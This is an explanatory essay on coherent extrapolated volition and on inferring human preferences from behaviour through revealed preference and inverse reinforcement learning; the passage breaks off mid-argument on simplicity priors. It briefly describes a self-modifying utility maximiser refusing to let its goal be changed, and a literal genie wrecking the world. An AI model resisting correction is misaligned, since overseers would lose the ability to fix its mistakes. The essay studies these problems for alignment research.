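# Inferring and Combining Human Utilities from Behaviour for Coherent Extrapolated Volition

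## What coherent extrapolated volition asks an AI to find out

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had grown up further together. Philosophers already had similar theories. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) place CEV among the "ideal preference" theories of value, which are based on what a person would want under better conditions rather than what the person wants now.

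To work out what people would want if they were better informed, an AI would first need some account of what each person wants now and how those wants lead to actions. Most of what anyone can observe of other people is behaviour, which reflects false beliefs, habits and mistakes as well as wants.

### Friendly AI and short lists of rules

CEV was Yudkowsky's answer to one part of a larger problem, which he called Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had applied that term to AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions help humans without harming them. This definition described a system's behaviour and left its internal design open. It also included systems far more capable than humans, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the system is unintelligent or misinformed.

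In 2004 Yudkowsky divided the problem of building a Friendly AI into three parts. Builders must keep the system's goal intact while it rewrites its own code, choose something nice for it to do, and find a framework for the goal that does not accidentally wipe out humanity. He thought the third part was the hardest. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. CEV concerns only the second part, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he offered no algorithm for it.

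Yudkowsky had several objections to the obvious alternative of giving an AI written rules, as Isaac Asimov did for his fictional robots. Moral rules work between people because they share an emotional psychology that lets them fill in what the speaker leaves out, which a mind built from scratch would lack. Even if the AI learned the rules correctly, it would still be missing any values the list omitted. He pictured human motivation as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with a term for each of hundreds of drives. Suppose ten commandments gave an AI rough copies of the first ten terms. The copies would contain errors, and the AI would give no weight to U₁₁ through U₂₄₅ (his illustrative number). If liberty were the eleventh term, the AI might protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

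His other objection is that the programmers could not correct their initial mistakes. A self-modifying machine that maximises a fixed utility function will not let anyone change that function, because the change would lead to less of what the function scores highly. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the principles were mistaken, and never planned a way to back out.

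Muehlhauser and Helm tested particular moral theories in a similar way. They imagined a genie with enormous power and no common sense that enforces whatever theory it is given across the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills space with the smallest possible minds, each repeating one blissful experience. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy desires, it rewires people to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that an AI could safely learn ethics from example cases, because it might learn a pattern that the examples share by coincidence.

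These are thought experiments, and Muehlhauser and Helm grant that they cannot show that every moral theory fails. There is better support for the narrower claim that short formulas leave things out and that omissions matter more as the machine becomes more powerful. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsically valuable things, which would not fit into a page of computer code. The entry also concedes that nobody can be certain of this without first settling what moral claims are about.

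### Fred and the two boxes

If the full list of what people care about exists only in people, an AI has to learn it from them, and the simplest method, doing as they ask, fails when they are mistaken about how to get what they want. In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*.

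Yudkowsky gave four descriptions of what goes wrong if a helper gives Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably regret his choice. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that it was box A. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. All four descriptions count against giving him box A, but they are different tests. A machine that could alter Fred's moods might leave him content with an empty box and free of regret, without having given him the box with the diamond.

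Knowing Fred's volition also does not settle how the helper should act. The helper could advise him, open both boxes, hand over box B, quietly move the diamond, or let him make his mistake and learn from it. Everyday help often involves the same short step from what someone asks for to what they would ask for if they knew more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The helper brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would ask for it if he could see the shelf.

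Yudkowsky's next example requires a longer extrapolation. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, would meet moral questions he cannot yet frame, and might turn into someone he would not now recognise. Different possible Freds would write different programs. Fred's present wishes are still relevant, though. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

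Yudkowsky did not recommend that people treat each other this way. He wrote that a human helper should go no further than a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering for someone's own good.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defined CEV in one sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained its parts. CEV is our wish if we "knew more", as Fred would if he had the facts about the boxes. It is also our wish if we "thought faster", which he stretched to include thinking better. For example, someone may plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

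Coherent extrapolated volition is also our wish if we "were more the people we wished we were". People have desires they would remove if they could. Muehlhauser and Helm give the mild example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. Yudkowsky's example is Fred's hatred of a man named Steve. This clause requires more of the AI than the first two, because correcting Fred's beliefs leaves his wants alone, while here the AI has to change some of his wants on the basis of others.

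The next provision is that we "had grown up farther together". People change by arguing and living with others, so an AI should not model the person someone would become by deciding everything alone. Yudkowsky admitted that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but he thought it no more so than individual volition. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour the general approach, single out this provision as especially vulnerable.

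Two more clauses limit what the AI does with the results. The extrapolation counts only where it "converges rather than diverges". If humanity's course depends on choices people have yet to make, the AI should keep the options open. Wishes must also "cohere rather than interfere", which for Yudkowsky depended on their strength and clarity as well as on how many people share them. The word "coherent" therefore does not imply that people will agree. In a remark preserved on the discussion forum LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the parts that do cohere. In his later example, the AI should prevent people from becoming paperclips, which nearly everyone might reject on reflection, but leave pizza toppings alone because opinion on them stays divided.

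The closing clauses apply to the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI has to find out which of their desires people think should count before it works out their volition. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky called the procedure a "dynamic", which takes in knowledge about a person and returns that person's volition. CEV is an initial dynamic, meant to find out what humanity would like in place of CEV.

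How far should anyone trust the output? Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for judging it, all of which he called ad hoc.

*Spread* measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. An AI might only be able to predict a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, because the outcome depends on chance events, unknown facts or a computation too large to run.

*Muddle* measures self-contradiction. For example, your volition is muddled if you would reject a banana if you had one but complain if you didn't. Fred's volition would be muddled if he refused even to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B but would be bewildered to find box A empty.

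*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, the person would readily agree. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, but the conclusion would then seem obvious. At long distance, their present self would find the volition incomprehensible.

The young AI is not supposed to guess when spread and muddle grow too large. Distance depends on how the person would respond to an explanation, so the AI cannot measure it from a list of the person's wants. It needs a model of how the person takes in arguments.

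### From obsolete essay to distant target

Yudkowsky expected the essay to hold good until late June 2004, then added that it had lasted two days. He withdrew only part of it. He had mixed up a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a sketch of a pleasant world to live in. After separating them, he moved his rules about how much action a given level of agreement should permit into the sketch. He thought the rest of the text was still close to the mark, although he also wrote that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

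Yudkowsky's later restatement of CEV, on Arbital, is a bigger change. He offers CEV as a goal only for builders who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated targets. He says the first advanced AI anyone builds should carry out limited tasks rather than pursue CEV, which a project's members might agree in advance to attempt with their second.

One of his reasons is general, that an AI on an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one with a bounded job. Others are specific to CEV. The goal refers to itself, and expressions such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" look complicated and contain value judgements. He expected builders to need a system that learns goals, then an agent built on top of it that can grasp what its builders mean, and only then CEV. In a 2023 note he went further, writing that CEV probably was not a good thing for humans at their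 present level of intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

The restatement also describes the individual part of the proposal more simply, as three directions of change: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. This doesn't make the first step easier, since the AI must still have a person to extrapolate from, no matter who builds it or when.

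### The evidence, and why behaviour matters

In 2004 Yudkowsky assumed that the AI could have detailed knowledge of a person such as Fred, perhaps including a complete readout of his brain-state or an approximate model of his mind. When asked whether the AI would treat people's wishes as a data set and extend the trends, he answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would try to approximate what would happen if that mind were given new knowledge or a year to think, or what opinions it would hold after fifty years of growing up. It could not work this out by extending trends in the person's past choices.

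If CEV aimed only at a few emergency measures on which almost everyone would agree, he thought crude models built from very little information might get some of them right. He also thought accuracy might be limited, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and builders who refused to create such simulations would have to accept less precise predictions.

Behaviour is a much poorer source than a brain readout, but it still matters because no existing technology can completely read out a living human brain, and people leave records of what they do and say everywhere. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and people are unreliable judges of themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm recount an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes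 the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Very few of the men noticed, and those who missed the swap gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and often get them wrong.

Even with perfect brain scans, behaviour would still matter as a test of the AI's models, because a model of Fred's mind that cannot predict what Fred does is a bad model. Yudkowsky relied on this kind of check. He wrote that if human judgement depended on something no machine could reproduce, the attempt to build CEV would fail early and harmlessly, when the AI found that it could not predict people's moral judgements.

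### Five terms and three tasks

The usual way to describe what a person wants is a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. Yudkowsky used the notation in his argument against short lists, but added that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so the formalism would differ to some degree from people's actual decisions. He thought this mismatch was minor compared with the harm from leaving out most drives.

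A utility function is at best an approximation of a real person's preferences, and the error is not always small. Arbital gives the example of a diner who picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No utility function can match these choices, because no numbers satisfy U(onions) > U(pineapple) > U(mushrooms) > U(onions). People do show circular preferences like these in experiments. Muehlhauser and Helm raise the possibility that the brain contains several valuation systems, one of which holds something like a consistent utility function that the others obscure.

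Other terms separate what a person wants from what the person does about it. Suppose a woman walks two streets to work and decides each morning whether to bring an umbrella. Her utility function might assign 10 to arriving dry with her hands free, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella to look after, and 0 to arriving soaked. A *reward function* gives the same information by scoring each action in each situation. Hers would give minus 2 for carrying the umbrella and minus 5 for each street she walks in the rain without it. The rewards for the three mornings total 0, minus 2 and minus 10, each ten less than the corresponding utility.

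Her *policy* describes what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Her *planner* is whatever turns her reward function into that policy. It includes her reasoning and her errors, such as trusting a bad weather app and forgetting the umbrella when she is in a hurry. A *model of a person* is a planner P and a reward function R that together produce the person's policy π, so that P(R) = π.

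We can now calculate the difference between her decision and her volition. The app gives a 60% chance of rain, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected score of minus 6, against minus 2 for taking it, and she takes it. If the true chance is 5%, leaving it has an expected score of only minus 0.5, so her volition is to leave it at home. An AI that knows R and the true chance of rain can work this out. An AI that has only watched her leave the house with an umbrella on several dry mornings might conclude that she likes carrying umbrellas, and that model would predict her behaviour on those mornings just as well.

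An AI pursuing CEV from behaviour would therefore have to *infer* a model of each person as they are, *extrapolate* what that person would want with better knowledge and thought, and *aggregate* the results across everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm end their case for the approach with questions about all three steps: how to get a coherent set of values out of the brain's tangled valuation processes, which extrapolation procedure to use and why, whose values to include, and how far those values would converge.

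The tasks overlap, because "had grown up farther together" means that the AI cannot finish extrapolating one person before it considers the others. But each task depends on inference, so an error in inference will affect its results. If the AI treats the woman's trust in the app as one of her wants, better knowledge will not correct that trust, and her extrapolated self will keep carrying an umbrella on sunny days.

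## Inferring a utility function from choices assumed rational

A person's utility function is easiest to infer if she makes no mistakes, because she then always chooses what she most wants from the available options. Economists studied this case first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on purchases alone, leaving out feelings that nobody could measure. If a shopper buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, her purchase *reveals* that she prefers X to Y. Samuelson required only that her choices be consistent, meaning that she never buys Y when she can afford X.

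Suppose coffee costs £2 a cup and tea £1, and a shopper spends £10 on four coffees and two teas. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £10 on two coffees and four teas. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost her only £8. The first purchase implies that she prefers the basket with more coffee, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function that rises with every extra cup fits both weeks. If she had instead bought two coffees and six teas the first week, and six coffees and two teas the second, the other week's basket would have cost £14 each time. That is more than the £10 she spent, so her purchases would not conflict.

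Inconsistency can also run through a longer circle, as with the diner's onions, pineapple and mushrooms. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such circles are the only obstacle. Take any finite list of prices and purchases. If it contains no circle, some utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford, and if it contains one, no such function exists. Afriat's proof builds the function by giving each basket i a utility Uᵢ and each week a positive number λᵢ, the worth of an extra pound to her that week. For every pair of weeks the numbers must satisfy

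Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (extra cost of basket j at week i's prices).

Numbers that satisfy all these conditions exist whenever the purchases contain no circle.

Afriat's theorem makes a shopper's rationality testable, but the test can be easy to pass. If prices stay fixed and only her income changes, any series of purchases that uses up her budget passes. Even when she passes, many different utility functions fit her purchases. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three baskets predict the same purchases as scores of 1, 2 and 300, so her purchases show how she ranks the baskets but not how much more she wants one than another. Yudkowsky needed that information for CEV because he wanted the strength of people's wishes to count.

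In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to infer a utility function from choices between lotteries. If a shopper's utility is set at 0 for water and 1 for coffee, and she is indifferent between a guaranteed tea and a lottery with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water, then tea has a utility of 0.8. The method requires her to rank all lotteries consistently, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. She must accept that a small enough chance of a bad outcome can be worth taking, and her preference between two lotteries must stay the same when a third is mixed into both in the same proportion. If she meets these conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and her choices determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit size, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

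### From single choices to inverse reinforcement learning

Samuelson's shopper starts over with each new budget, but many choices change what a person can do next. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from sequences of such choices. Economists had already developed a parallel method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they have converged on similar mathematics.

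Both fields describe a person's *environment* as a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next situation. A reward's value to the person is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next situation.

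An IRL method also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how rewards lead to a person's actions. Ng and Russell assumed that the person always takes the action with the highest long-run value. This assumption alone is too weak, because a reward function that scores everything equally makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Early methods therefore picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). This rule is a convention, since the behaviour fits the other candidate reward functions equally well.

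Assuming that people always choose perfectly is also too strict. If someone picks coffee a hundred times and tea once in the same situation, only utility functions that value the two drinks equally fit those choices. In 2006 Nathan Ratliff and colleagues loosened the margin method to tolerate some suboptimal behaviour. Most later work followed Brian Ziebart and colleagues, whose 2008 maximum-entropy method included noise in the model of behaviour.

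### The noisy-choice rule

For a single choice, the rule makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(b × utility):

P(option) = exp(b × U(option)) ÷ the sum of exp(b × U) over all the options.

The number b measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. At b = 0 she picks at random, and as b grows, the probability that she picks her best option approaches 1. For sequences of choices, the long-run value of each action replaces U.

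Taking logarithms gives log(P(coffee) ÷ P(tea)) = b × (U(coffee) − U(tea)). We can therefore measure differences in utility from how often someone chooses each option, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern needed lotteries to do this.

Suppose an AI considers two hypotheses about the shopper, that coffee's utility to her is one unit higher than tea's or one unit lower. It assumes b is 2 and starts with even odds. If she prefers coffee, the rule gives a probability of about 0.88 that she chooses coffee and 0.12 that she chooses tea. If she prefers tea, the two numbers swap. Each time she chooses coffee, the AI multiplies the odds that she prefers it by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e² or about 7.4. Each time she chooses tea, it divides the odds by the same amount. After three coffees and one tea, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the AI assigns a probability of 0.98 to her preferring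 coffee.

Much of this confidence comes from the assumptions. With b = 0.5, the same four drinks give odds of only 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. The AI also considered only two sizes of preference. If she kept choosing coffee three times in four, the best-fitting gap at b = 2 would be about 0.55 units, which matches neither hypothesis.

Realistic problems have far too many candidate reward functions to compare one by one, so IRL programs search in a loop:

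1. Guess a reward function, usually a weighted sum of features such as distance, traffic and scenery.
2. Compute the long-run value of every action under that guess, and apply the noisy-choice rule to get a simulated person.
3. Compare the simulated behaviour with the real record. Raise the reward for whatever the real person does more often than the simulation, lower it for whatever she does less often, and go back to step 2.

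The planning in step 2 takes a lot of computation. A problem with ten variables of ten values each has ten billion situations, so large applications rely on approximations such as neural networks. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

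Economists in this tradition assume that a person always picks what is best for her at the time, and they attribute the noise in her choices to day-to-day shifts in her tastes that an observer cannot see. Maximum-entropy IRL instead models her as someone who gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts lead to the same equations if the hidden shifts follow a Gumbel distribution with a matching scale. In that case, no record of her situations and actions can tell the two accounts apart.

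Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about variety for its own sake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the bonus as a rough model of someone who allows for her own mistakes. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several changes would be slightly faster if she caught every connection. The choice of account doesn't affect predictions, but it would affect CEV. If the shopper's tastes shift, she wanted the one tea that afternoon, but if the noise stands for mistakes, clearer thought would have prevented that choice.

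### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even if a person follows the noisy-choice rule exactly, her choices do not reveal her whole reward function. A reward function is *identifiable* if the evidence determines it except for differences that do not matter for what the AI will use it for.

The simplest ambiguity is in shift and scale. Adding 10 to every score changes no choice. Doubling every score also changes nothing for a perfect chooser, but for a noisy one it has the same effect as doubling b, because the rule uses only the product of b and the scores. A gap of one unit with b = 2 predicts the same behaviour as a gap of two units with b = 1. Skalse and Abate show that an AI with the wrong b still ranks all policies correctly if the person otherwise fits the model. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of one person's behaviour, but it makes different people's utilities hard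 to compare.

*Reward shaping* is less obvious. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed that one can attach any number h(s) to each situation s and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

without changing the best policy. The person receives an advance on entering a situation and repays it on leaving, so the advances cancel over time.

For example, a woman can walk to work by the main street, which leads to a corner with a café, or by a back lane, which leads to a park. She dislikes both. Her reward is minus 5 for the main street, minus 3 for the lane, and 0 for the rest of either walk, so she usually takes the lane. If h is 4 at the corner and 0 elsewhere, and we ignore discounting because the walk is short, the reward for the main street becomes minus 1 and the reward for the leg from the corner to the office becomes minus 4. The totals for the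 two routes are still minus 5 and minus 3, so the new rewards predict the same walks.

If roadworks then divert the main street to the park, she never reaches the corner, so the advance is never deducted. The altered rewards are now minus 1 for the main street and minus 3 for the lane, so they favour the main street, although she would still take the lane.

An AI can always fit a person's behaviour by using the logarithm of the probability of each action as its reward, because the noisy-choice rule with b = 1 then reproduces that behaviour exactly. This reward function treats every action as something the person wants for its own sake. Someone who saves for retirement would appear to enjoy paying into a pension, and the model would predict that she would keep paying after learning that the fund had collapsed.

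An AI may also be unable to tell whether a person cares about an action itself or its consequences. While the woman in the earlier umbrella example trusts her weather app, her behaviour fits both a dislike of walking in the rain and a flat penalty of 6 for leaving the umbrella at home, so the AI cannot tell which reward function is hers. Once she learns that rain is unlikely, she leaves the umbrella behind, but under the flat penalty she would still carry it.

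Skalse and Abate prove that if someone follows the noisy-choice rule and b is known, the only ambiguities left in her utility function are shaping and this kind of redistribution between possible outcomes. The utility functions that still fit her choices all rank policies in the same order in the environment where the AI observed her. If she instead chose perfectly, her choices would identify the best policies but almost never fix the ranking of the rest, because she would never show how much worse her second choice would have been.

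These results assume that the AI knows her whole policy, including what she does in rare situations. It learns nothing about situations she cannot reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability results to a much wider class of environments. It finds that two reward functions predict the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to the reward in situations the behaviour has no chance of reaching. In practice, rare situations cause a similar problem, because a finite record may not include them.

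Comparing plans in an unchanged environment doesn't require the exact reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward function in the shaping family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so even the log-probability reward is good enough. The exact reward function matters when the environment or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to read the rewards as a description of what the person cares about. Both reasons apply to CEV. Giving people better knowledge changes what they expect their actions to lead to, and the AI then has to distinguish what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means.

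### Recovering rewards that transfer

With ten situations and three actions in each, a policy contains 20 independent probabilities and the reward function contains 30 numbers, so the policy leaves ten numbers undetermined. Economists often supply the missing ten by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, for instance by scoring "do nothing" as zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other conventions, such as fixing the average reward in each situation, which might come from historical data on the outcomes of standard medical care.

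A convention of this kind picks out a single reward function, which need not be the true one. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about the fixed action can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give false predictions once circumstances change. They also point out that these methods usually assume the person's beliefs are correct. Some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour. The AI can make those predictions safely, but it has to check which ones they are.

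Observing the person in a different environment provides new evidence. In the umbrella example, a week in which she believes rain is unlikely would show whether she dislikes getting wet or dislikes leaving the umbrella at home. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, distinguished harmless differences of shift and scale from ambiguity that can be removed by observing optimal behaviour in enough environments. In 2021 Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough. If the same reward function guides the person in both, and actions have sufficiently different consequences in each, her two policies determine her rewards up to a constant.

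That proof assumes complete knowledge of both policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly its conclusion can fail with a finite record of behaviour. In the paper's example, a person prefers one of two situations, but her actions have almost no influence on which comes next. Two such environments can meet the mathematical condition for recovering her rewards. Yet a reward function that reverses all her preferences fits her behaviour perfectly in one and almost perfectly in the other, because she has so little opportunity to show what she wants. In a third environment, where actions do control what comes next, the reversed rewards lead to very bad choices.

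Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ by the angle between the sets of reward changes that would go undetected in each. For a given error in fitting the observed behaviour, a wider angle means a smaller possible loss in any new environment. They tested this on a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent north in one environment and east in the other. Stronger wind made the environments differ more, and the recovered rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the controls rearranged.

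The theoretical guarantee is weak, though. For the usual noisy-choice rule, the bound on the loss grows exponentially as the person plans further ahead or chooses less noisily. The bound describes the worst case, so typical results may be much better.

Skalse and Abate prove that if an AI has observed only one environment, even a tiny change in the consequences of actions, or in the discount factor, can leave reward functions that fit the old behaviour as far apart as their measure allows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that recovered rewards transfer to nearby environments with limited loss. The results are compatible because only Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the candidate rewards. Without a limit, reward shaping can add arbitrarily large terms that cancel out in the old environment, and a slight change in where an action leads stops them from fully cancelling. An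 AI that has good reason to rule out extreme rewards can therefore trust its model through small changes, but the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky wanted CEV to extrapolate would be a larger change.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents the latest work, a method for choosing which environments to observe. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative about what is still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn equally transferable rewards. But in environments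 outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how much more data is collected.

Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory, where the weight or friction of objects is easy to change. An AI studying people would mostly have to wait for prices, jobs and laws to change, and would have to know that people's wants had stayed the same in the meantime. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the AI knows b, although small departures from the model of the person add only proportionate errors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the AI knows nothing about how a person turns wants into actions, watching her in more environments may not resolve the ambiguity.

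## Why many models of a person fit the same behaviour

Shift, scale and shaping leave a reward function uncertain even when an AI knows exactly how the person turns rewards into actions. With real people, it doesn't know this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that more observation would not provide this knowledge. In his "easy goal inference problem", an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find some reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants, and Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

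Modellers usually judge a model by how accurately it predicts behaviour, and the table already does this perfectly. An AI that acts on it will do whatever the person would have done, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, the AI has to know which of her actions are mistakes, and the table does not include that information. Christiano therefore considered modelling her mistakes the main part of the work.

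A commenter on his essay gave an example. Someone asks a man whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and will shoot him in the foot if he answers incorrectly. He guesses wrong. An AI that assumes people always choose what is best for them must conclude that he wanted a bullet in his foot. If it allows for his limited ability to calculate, it concludes only that he could not work out the digit.

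Christiano accepted that simple error models, such as the noisy-choice rule, are good enough for narrow tasks like driving somewhere, but doubted they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions, he wrote, come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. He expected a full description of human error to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. This judgement about difficulty left open whether a clever enough method could extract the errors from the table.

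### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their paper on Occam's razor, proved that no method can infer what a person wants and how rational they are from their policy π alone, even if the AI knows π perfectly. They call a planner and a reward function *compatible* with π if together they produce it.

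Their opening theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π under some planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. For example, the woman with the umbrella might have a reward function that gives her 10 points for arriving soaked. Combined with a planner that makes her carry an umbrella whatever she wants, this reward function correctly predicts what she does every morning, so further observation cannot count against the model.

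Behaviour does rule out some combinations of rewards and planner. For example, the woman cannot both want to be soaked and have a perfectly rational planner. But the evidence only supports claims of the form "either her rewards are like this or her planner is like that". Armstrong and Mindermann find an example in work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the preferences of simulated diners walking among a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and a chain of doughnut stores. The method worked well, but it considered only six planners, none of which worked against the diner's wants. Even then, one result was that either a diner's choices were very noisy or he failed to foresee that a nearby doughnut store would tempt him.

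Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The person's reward function corresponds to the "ought" and her behaviour to the "is". To infer her reward function from her behaviour, the AI needs an assumption about how her wants affect what she does.

Their next theorem measures how badly the AI could do. *Regret* is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. Suppose that the AI has finished observing and now chooses a policy of its own, perhaps in an environment where actions have different consequences. For any policy it chooses,

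worst regret of that policy ≥ ½ × the worst regret of any policy,

where "worst" means the largest value over all reward functions whose scores lie between −1 and 1.

The proof takes the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. If the best is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, the largest possible regret is 10. If the AI's policy is worth 5 or less, the AI's regret is at least 5. If it is worth more than 5, say 7, the proof reverses the sign of every reward. The AI's policy is then worth −7 and the best available policy is worth 0, so the AI's regret is 7. So one of the two reward functions gives a regret of at least 5, and by the opening theorem, both fit whatever the AI observed.

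An AI that studied the woman for decades gets the same worst-case guarantee as one that never observed her. However, the bound does not measure how likely the worst case is. If the AI had good reason to think that hardly anyone wants to be soaked, its expected loss could be small.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially the same bound in 2017, for an AI that receives a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer thought the paper's important contribution was its discussion of simplicity.

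### A man who drinks every evening

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A planner that forces a woman to carry an umbrella against her wishes seems like a contrivance that Occam's razor should rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it does, using three compatible pairs that they call degenerate because none captures anything a reader would recognise as what the person wants.

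A man can pour himself a whisky each evening or leave the bottle in the cupboard, and he always pours one. The degenerate pairs explain this choice as follows.

| Pair | How the planner chooses | Score for drinking | Score for not drinking | What an assisting AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 | 0 | Keep the bottles coming |
| Indifferent | Drinks, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
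| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 | 0 | Take the bottle away |

All three pairs predict that he will drink tomorrow, and all three will be right.

The anti-greedy pair gives −1 to whatever he does in every situation. An AI that used it would stop him from doing what worries his friends, which they might welcome, but it would also stop him from feeding his dog and ringing his sister. The greedy pair gives the highest score to everything he does, so an AI that used it to choose on his behalf could only copy him, as with Christiano's perfectly accurate table. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same construction, a utility of 1 for whatever action the policy picks, to show that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility.

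A sensible model of the man would be more complicated. Perhaps he wants to unwind after work and feel well in the morning, but gives too much weight to the next hour and often goes to the cupboard out of habit. An AI with this model might help him find another way to unwind. The same behaviour also fits a model in which he wants tense evenings and bad mornings but plans as if he wanted the opposite, so he still drinks the whisky. An AI with that model would try to make him miserable.

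### Why a preference for short descriptions does not help

To apply Occam's razor exactly, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose the shortest program for the drinker's whole policy, meaning what he would do in every situation, is a million bits long. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces that policy, so no program for a compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits.

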